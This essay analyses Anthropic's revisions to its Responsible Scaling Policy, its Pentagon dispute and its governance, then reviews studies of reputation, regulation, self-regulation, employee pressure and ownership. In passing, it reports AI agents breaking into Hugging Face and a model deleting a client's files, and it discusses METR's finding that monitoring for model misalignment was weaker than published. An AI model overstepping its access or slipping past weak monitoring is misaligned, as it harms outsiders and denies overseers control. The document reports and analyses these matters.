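Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It promised that if a model reached a given capability, it would have matching safeguards ready or would stop. Anthropic (2023) based its safety levels loosely on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its own models at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe, such as one that killed thousands of people, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

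Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It added in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called the pause perhaps the most notable part of a policy the company was adopting unilaterally.

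The promise had an exception, which Anthropic later widened. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

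The policy changed what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company could no longer rule out that a new model would help amateurs produce chemical or biological weapons, so it applied its level 3 safeguards, including software that screens questions and answers on those subjects. But about a week before it had to meet the level 3 security standard, Anthropic made that standard easier by excluding theft by sophisticated insiders. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the reasons that few employees could steal a model and that they did not significantly affect the risk, which may be true.

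### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced the general promise to pause with promises that depend on competitors.

| Version | What Anthropic promised if its safeguards were not ready |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause or delay, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | To pause or delay, unless a rival was reaching the same threshold without equivalent safeguards |
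| 3.0, February 2026 | To delay a "highly capable" model if Anthropic had a clear lead, or if all its close rivals had strong safeguards |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same as 3.0, with a statement that it might also pause in other cases |

A "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic still promises to delay if nobody is close behind or if its rivals are being equally careful, the two situations in which delay would hurt it least. If several companies are close together and some are careless, Anthropic has promised only to consider stopping.

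Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals on which it would grade itself. By April, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had achieved two of these goals. One was to launch some ambitious security research projects, so starting them was enough to meet it.

### Anthropic's reasons

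Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an unnamed executive, whom Gallagher identifies as Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

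Anthropic had rejected a version of this argument in its 2023 footnote. It also conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It therefore gave up the promise before it had to pause to keep it, and without using the exception already available to it.

When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also said that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic added that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that more capable models would need, citing a report by the research organisation RAND which found that no one could yet fully protect a model against the most capable state hackers.

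A threshold for AI research illustrates the ambiguity. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, but admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that it could, and that the judgement was more subjective than the company would like. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of misalignment. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the scaling policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

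That timing fits Hermle and Leicht's forecast that companies would discard safety frameworks once they became inconvenient. But Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage anyway, and staff had been discussing the rewrite for a year.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a more candid account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without stopping development, possibly for years. In a passage Gallagher quotes, he wrote that the old rules therefore created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

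Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He has a large financial interest in the company's success, so his defence of the change is weak evidence that it was right. His description of the pressure deserves more weight because it goes against that interest, making Anthropic's earlier safety assessments look less trustworthy.

He is right that if finding a dangerous capability obliges a company to stop, its staff have a reason to test less thoroughly or to call the results inconclusive. But Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and addressed this problem by letting an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

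### Who had relied on the promise

Critics objected that people had believed the promise. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and others said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can revise whenever it likes, and Anthropic had not advertised the policy as one it could revise at will.

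Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. They disliked the new version of the policy at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not keep, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also note that, by its own argument, Anthropic should press governments harder for rules that bind everyone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did so that autumn when he called for a slowdown.

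Public criticism had some effect. Anthropic added the sentence about pausing in other cases after readers complained that the policy was unclear, but the addition did not restore the promise.

### A separate document for California

Two months before it dropped the pause, Anthropic had separated the policy from its legal obligations. It could have submitted the Responsible Scaling Policy as the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, but in December 2025 it published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for that purpose. Gallagher found that this document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

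Anthropic said in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that the law would ensure that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as competition intensified. But the pause appeared only in Anthropic's voluntary policy, so the company could drop it without changing the document that the state can enforce. Anthropic dropped the pause openly, which was better than doing so quietly, but the law did not prevent the change.

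Having two documents is reasonably defensible, because the law exposes a company to fines for ambitious promises but not for minimal ones. The compliance document also covers cyberattacks, which version 3.0 does not list among its main dangers. Still, a company that expected to honour the pause would have lost little by including it in both documents.

### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, announced in July 2025. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply-chain risk" unless it agreed to the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused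 on 26 February, two days after the company published version 3.0 of its scaling policy.

The government carried out the threat. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth announced the designation, which is meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. It can stop defence contractors from using a product in their military work. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Huamani (2026) in *Judge*. As race models would predict, a competitor took business that Anthropic had given up.

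Anthropic sued in March. Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures on 26 March. In her final ruling, on 27 August, she found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after designating it a supply chain risk, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)).

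A second case concerns a designation under a different rule. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend that designation while it considered the case (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026)). The case was still pending when Lin ruled. A week after that ruling, a senior Pentagon official said Anthropic remained a designated risk (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026)).

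Anthropic did not regain the Pentagon's business by winning in court. Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and MeriTalk reports that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other systems by June. The department planned to finish by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

### What the refusal cost

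The contract was small compared with Anthropic's revenue. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, and its growth rates imply about $4.7 billion for the first quarter. At the first-quarter rate, the contract could have paid at most about four days' revenue.

The designation was a much larger threat, because companies that sell to the Pentagon might stop using Claude. Anthropic's executives told the court that it could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026, though they had a legal reason to give a high figure. Revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter, to about $11.6 billion, but it might have grown faster without the dispute.

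Anthropic also benefited. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after the designation. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting the two limits, which suggests that the refusal helped Anthropic's reputation among people it might want to hire. But signing a letter is much easier than resigning, so the letter is weak evidence of how many would move.

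A long pause in development would probably have cost Anthropic far more than losing the contract. If a three-month pause had held second-quarter revenue at the first quarter's level, the company would have lost about $6.8 billion, or 34 times the contract's maximum value. The comparison is rough because existing models could have kept attracting customers during a pause, and the designation put other revenue at risk. Still, this difference may be one reason the company could keep its limits on military use more easily than its promise to pause.

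The refusal also left most military uses of Claude unaffected. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced the designation. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

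Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, so human approval may add little protection unless many people are checking them. A ban on fully autonomous weapons could therefore leave much of the danger in place. Amodei's uncertainty suggests that Anthropic could not easily check how the military used its model.

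### Mythos Preview and METR's review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access only to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives evidence that the danger was real. It describes how the model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures.

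Anthropic gave up immediate sales by restricting Mythos Preview, even though version 3.0 of its scaling policy had no cyberattack threshold that required the restriction. But an attack carried out with the model could have led to lawsuits and new regulation, and scarcity was also good publicity. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve the model widely. The restriction is evidence against the narrow forecast, but it does little to show whether the company acted out of conviction.

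Anthropic's internal conduct is a harder test, because customers can't observe it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had advised Anthropic on its first scaling policy when METR was called ARC Evals. On 20 October 2026 it published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

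METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Economists' models of reputation predict this kind of weakness. But Anthropic let outsiders see the unflattering evidence, even though it had said when it introduced the risk reports in February that its models did not yet require an outside review.

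The finding also makes the lack of a required pause more important. Limited capability protects the public only until the models improve. After that, safety will depend on the safeguards that METR found inadequate. Under its first scaling policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if those safeguards were not ready.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes two arrangements that leave public shareholders with almost no control:

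- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own shares in the company, elects a majority of the board.
- The seven co-founders control a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. They lose this power if fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share for 90 days.

The founders have each promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, which they can do without losing that vote. This weakens their financial reason to put profit first, although the remaining 20 percent could still make them very rich.

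The Trust has gained some authority over safety. Since April 2026 it has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. But Anthropic's board only has to consult the Trust before changing the scaling policy, and the pause was dropped under that arrangement. One reader of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a 2023 forum post about the policy and the Trust, had already doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check. Anthropic also lets fewer employees check its work. Since July it has had to show the fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, whereas all staff with regular clearance could read them before. It says some of the information has become too sensitive to share so widely.

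These arrangements protect the founders from shareholders, but not from the need for money. Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Hermle and Leicht's argument about pressure from investors therefore doesn't apply to Anthropic, but their argument about computing suppliers still applies almost fully. Founders with secure votes may still feel unable to pause when the company has committed to spend that much.

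### Whether safety is the product

A sceptic could explain both February decisions by saying that Anthropic profits from its reputation for safety. Banks, hospitals and law firms may pay more for a model from a company they consider careful, and researchers may choose to work there for the same reason. On this view, accepting the Pentagon's terms would have hurt that reputation more than dropping the scaling policy promise did, because the whole country was watching the Pentagon dispute and mainly specialists had read the policy.

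The explanation fits, but incentives could also have explained the opposite decisions. If Anthropic had kept the pause and accepted the Pentagon's terms, the same sceptic could have said that specialists matter most for hiring and that the government is a valuable customer. An outsider also could not have estimated in February whether the gain in reputation would outweigh the damage from the designation.

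Anthropic's leaders may have believed that refusing the Pentagon's terms would do some good and that pausing while rivals continued would not, which is consistent with Kaplan's remark to TIME. However, OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's work almost immediately, so the argument that rivals will carry on regardless applied to the refusal as well. Anthropic seems to have treated surveillance and autonomous weapons as things it should not take part in, whatever others did, and catastrophic risk as something to reduce across the industry. In its 2023 footnote, the company had taken the stricter attitude to catastrophic risk too. The change made it much easier to keep competing, which is a reason to suspect that the company's interests influenced its leaders' reasoning, even if they were sincere.

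As with OpenAI, what Anthropic does in future when it gets no publicity would be more informative than the decisions it has already made. If it strengthens the monitoring that METR criticised, before an accident or a law forces it to, concern for its public image will explain less of its conduct.

### Verdicts

| Conduct | Narrow forecast | Broad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Applying the level 3 safeguards, May 2025 | Partly right | Hit |
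| Writing a separate compliance document, December 2025 | Hit | Hit |
| Dropping the unilateral pause, February 2026 | Hit | Hit |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Miss | Unscorable |
| Restricting Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Miss | Hit |
| Monitoring its own models, to July 2026 | Unscorable | Unscorable |

The verdict on the pause is based on Hermle and Leicht's forecast. It repeats, for one company, the earlier verdict on four companies' pledges, so a total should count the two verdicts as one. The other verdicts are based on reconstructed forecasts.

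The narrow forecast was partly right about May 2025 because Anthropic narrowed the security standard before applying it. The broad forecast was right about the compliance document because few customers read such filings, so a thin one would do little harm to Anthropic's reputation. Neither forecast can be scored on the monitoring because the examples that troubled METR are not public.

A forecaster who assumed that Anthropic would keep its promises would have been right about its refusal of the Pentagon's terms but wrong about the pause. Assuming that it would act as it had before would have worked better, since it had already loosened its scaling policy several times and, according to Amodei, its military contracts had never included the two uses he refused.

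## What reputation, regulation, staff and founders change, in larger samples

Anthropic's decisions, like those of most companies in the other cases, have several possible explanations. Studies of hundreds or thousands of companies can separate the causes better. Most of these studies concern recalls, pollution and workplace injuries, so they are only a rough guide to software companies.

### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

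Economists usually estimate the reputational penalty from share prices. They compare a company's shares with the wider market in the days around bad news, then subtract fines, damages and repair costs from the loss. If a company worth $10 billion falls 1.5 percent relative to the market, or $150 million, and those costs come to $50 million, the reputational penalty is the other $100 million. This figure is only as reliable as the estimate of the costs, and it may include investors' fear of stricter regulation.

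*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) applied this method to recalls of drugs and cars, including 63 car recalls between 1975 and 1981. Shareholders lost about twelve times the direct cost of the recalls. Competitors' shares also fell, which suggests investors were partly worried about the whole industry.

The original study's finding on car recalls is weaker than its finding on drug recalls. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls after correcting problems in the data, and found little evidence that the recalls significantly reduced the value of the makers or their rivals. Food recalls cause modest losses. Pork Business' *Meat and Poultry Recalls* describes research in which meat companies' shares fell by an average of 0.63 percent within five days of a recall, and by 1.15 percent if the meat was a health hazard. Those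 figures include the cost of the recall.

On average, companies suffer hardly any reputational penalty for pollution. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied 478 violations by American companies between 1980 and 2000, including 148 with known fines, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. Share values fell significantly, but only by about as much as the legal penalties, and companies with larger penalties lost more. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the old data and on newer cases, and again found an average reputational penalty too small to distinguish from zero. Some polluters may still have lost customers, because a few large losses might not show up in the average.

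The usual explanation is that customers punish harm to themselves but not harm to strangers. Someone who has bought a faulty drug has reason to expect another and will pay less for the brand, whereas a paint factory that pollutes a distant river still sells its customers the same paint. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo tested this explanation in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), using penalties imposed on British financial firms. On average, the firms' reputational losses were almost nine times the fines, but firms whose misconduct hurt third parties rather than customers or investors suffered no such losses.

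AI companies can harm both their clients and outsiders. A model that deletes a client's files hurts someone who can switch to a competitor, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face hurt a company that had not asked OpenAI for anything. A broad forecaster should therefore expect reputation to make AI companies more careful about errors that annoy clients than about disasters that would mostly hurt other people, and should base forecasts about those disasters mainly on the law. Even a large fall in the share price deters misconduct only if the managers responsible expect the fall and would suffer from it, which was apparently not the case at Volkswagen.

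### Inspections

Safety inspections are a good test of regulation because governments sometimes inspect workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in dangerous Californian industries with 409 similar uninspected ones. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5 percent and their cost by 26 percent, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's review of the study. Sales, employment and the companies' chances of survival did not measurably change.

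The Department of Labor rated this evidence as only moderate. The researchers did not know the full list from which California drew the inspected workplaces, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves. The two groups could therefore have differed in some way the researchers did not measure.

The same three researchers then studied a federal programme that used a lottery to choose which of 13,251 hazardous workplaces to inspect between 2001 and 2010. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, reports a smaller effect. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work fell by 4 percent at inspected workplaces over about four years. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7 percent of the time.

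That estimate is probably too low, because within three years inspectors also visited 24 percent of the workplaces that the lottery had not selected. In the published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 percent. An inspection cost the government about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 per injury prevented. They calculated that inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where a visit would help most.

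Inspections therefore prevent some injuries, but not most of them. The effect may be smaller for AI, at least at first, because no one has yet settled how to measure whether an AI model is safe. Workplace inspectors, by contrast, can recognize an unguarded machine and tell the owner how to fix it.

### A voluntary code in the chemical industry

No inspectors check whether AI companies keep most of their promises. The closest large-scale comparison is Responsible Care, a safety programme that the American chemical industry's trade association started in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply during the 1980s, especially after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Members assessed their own progress, and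 a decade later the association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with those of similar-sized plants in the same line of business. Companies that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, were dirtier than average for their type of production and then improved more slowly than non-members.

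The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That test had little statistical power, because it relied on the few companies that joined or left the programme during the period. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that the programme failed to reduce pollution than that it made pollution worse. The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a before-and-after comparison of members alone would have made the programme look successful.

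Industry self-regulation may reduce accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership in the industry's self-regulation program prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. Because careful companies may have been more likely to join, they based this estimate on differences in membership linked to pressure from pollution regulators. They assumed that this pressure did not affect accidents directly, which is debatable because a company under scrutiny for its emissions might also repair its valves. When they instead compared members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

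In related work, the two economists estimated that membership raised toxic pollution by about 16 percent. If both results are right, the same companies became more careful about explosions and less careful about emissions. Incentives could explain this, since an explosion destroys the company's plant and kills its workers, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs informed outsiders who can impose penalties. Their example was the nuclear power industry's safety institute, which has twice given the federal regulator its own assessment of a plant, leading in one case to a shutdown order. But outside checking without penalties may not be enough. From 2005 the chemical association required members to get certified by an outside body, and Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants (*The effects of third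 party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*).

Frontier safety frameworks share some weaknesses with the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, because the companies choose their own targets and mostly judge their own progress. Going only by that industry's record, a forecaster would expect a framework to change conduct mainly where an accident would hurt the company itself.

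### Google's employees and Project Maven

Employees can put pressure on a company even when its customers don't care. In the best-known example in technology, Google staff protested against the company supplying software for Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI. After staff learned of the contract in early 2018, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told employees that it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. A week later it published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

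Google gave up fairly little. The Intercept reported on internal emails in which Google staff expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, less than one day's revenue for Google's parent company at the time. The protest did not stop Project Maven, because Palantir took over much of the work. By 2026 Maven was selecting targets in the war on Iran.

Google removed the promise about weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika explained in a blog post that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. By then Google's employees also had less power. The company had announced 12,000 job cuts in 2023, and in 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

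The narrow and broad forecasts are both reconstructed. The narrow forecast was wrong about Google's withdrawal in 2018 and right about the removal of the promise in 2025. The broad forecast can't be scored for 2018, because an outsider could count the signatures but could not know how many more engineers would resign or how much Pentagon business Google hoped to win later. The broad forecast was right about 2025, because the dismissals had already shown that Google feared its staff less than before.

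In 2026, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed the letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, but OpenAI kept its deal with the Pentagon.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The largest staff letter about AI safety came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that work. A copy of the list saved on the first day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) has 1,134 signatures, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August.

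Unlike the Maven protesters, the letter's signatories were not opposing their managers. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a company statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman telling a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare. Yet 267 of the first-day signatories, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. Some may value their privacy, but others may have doubted that their employers would welcome even this letter.

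Managers could easily support the letter because it didn't ask them to give up anything. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that it requests tools for slowing down, in case a slowdown becomes necessary. The letter addresses this request to the government and says that competition discourages every company from slowing down alone. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

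In September the main sponsors of three state AI laws called on the companies to work together on pacing development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The accord that companies signed at the White House that month set no limit on the speed of development. The effort requested in the July letter is long-term, so neither forecast can be scored on it yet.

### When employee pressure works

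No known study follows a large sample of staff protests about safety, including failed ones, and checks years later whether any gains lasted. The available evidence is indirect. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield reviewed several campaigns, including the one against Maven, and attributed their success largely to the shortage of AI researchers, which made companies anxious to keep them. He worked from prominent campaigns, so his review cannot show how often such pressure fails.

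*The Nixon-in-China Effect* (Briscoe and Safford, 2008) has a better sample. It traces the spread of health benefits for employees' unmarried partners among the 500 largest American companies. Employee activists helped win the benefits at companies that adopted them early, and the practice became normal after companies known for resisting activists adopted it too. This suggests that a concession is more secure once rivals have made it, whereas Google risked losing business to others when it made its promise about weapons. But employees may campaign harder for their own benefits than for the safety of strangers.

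Hiring experiments show that applicants care about an employer's purpose. Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List (2019) set up a real data-entry business and found that mentioning its work for charitable causes in job advertisements raised applications by about a quarter. Data-entry workers may differ from AI researchers, who can choose among several employers offering very high salaries.

This evidence still supports a rough rule that employee pressure is most likely to work when the staff are hard to replace and the company gives up little by conceding. Its effects are likely to fade when either condition changes. In 2023 OpenAI's staff had enough power to bring back a dismissed chief executive, so a forecast also depends on what the staff want.

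### Managers and owners

*Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) tested whether individual managers affect how companies behave. It followed about 500 top managers who moved between large American companies from 1969 to 1999. If a manager borrowed heavily or made many acquisitions at one company and again at the next, the pattern probably came from the manager. Knowing who the managers were improved predictions of investment, borrowing and profitability by a few percentage points, after allowing for differences between companies and years.

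The finding has a serious weakness, because boards choose managers to suit their plans. A company that wants to expand hires someone known for expanding, and the expansion then looks like the manager's doing. *Managers with and without Style* (2013), by Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce, examined chief executives who left because of death, illness or ordinary retirement, so the board had not chosen the timing. Company policies changed no more than usual after those departures. Neither study measured safety, so they give little support to forecasts based on a chief executive's character, especially at a company with an independent board.

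Ownership has a more direct link to safety. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), found that injury rates at American companies were 5 to 15 percent higher in years when profits met or barely beat analysts' forecasts. Managers had apparently cut safety spending or pushed workers harder to reach the target. This is some of the best evidence for the narrow forecast, and it suggests that owners who ignore quarterly results could make a company safer.

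Studies of pollution support the same conclusion. Pascual Berrone and colleagues (2010) found that, among 194 American companies, family-controlled ones polluted less, particularly in their local area. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2020) found that independent private companies polluted less and incurred fewer penalties than listed companies. Private companies owned by investment funds did no better than listed ones, so avoiding the stock market is not enough if the owners still want quick returns. Ownership was not randomly assigned in these studies, and families may prefer to keep businesses that are easier to run cleanly.

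Foundations own several large Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that such companies replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than others. These findings are encouraging for the foundation that controls OpenAI and for Anthropic's trust, but a company can survive for a long time without behaving safely. In 2023 the British drug industry's association suspended Novo Nordisk for two years over its promotion of a weight-loss drug, even though a foundation holds most of the votes in the company.

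Mark Zuckerberg's record at Meta shows that founder control removes a constraint but doesn't determine what the founder does next. It can also protect serious misconduct. Elizabeth Holmes had more than 99 percent of the votes at Theranos, a blood-testing company whose machines did not work reliably, so no other shareholder could remove her. In 2016 the company had to void two years of results from its machines, and Holmes later went to prison for defrauding investors. Forecasters should therefore expect a wider range of conduct when a founder has control, and use the founder's past decisions to judge which end of that range is more likely.

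### Valuable technologies that people left alone

The research group AI Impacts has collected cases of "resisted technological temptations", technologies that people did not pursue, or pursued much more slowly than they could have, despite large apparent gains. The cases include nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These cases contradict the claim that someone will always build whatever is profitable.

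AI Impacts looked for cases of restraint and did not count the technologies that companies rushed to sell, so its cases cannot show how often restraint happens. The value of a technology that nobody built is also a guess. Nuclear power may have stalled partly because it was expensive, in which case there was less temptation to resist. Where regulators or public opposition made a technology unprofitable, the broad incentive-based forecast would have predicted restraint. Companies can also resume work they have put aside, as Google did with military AI.
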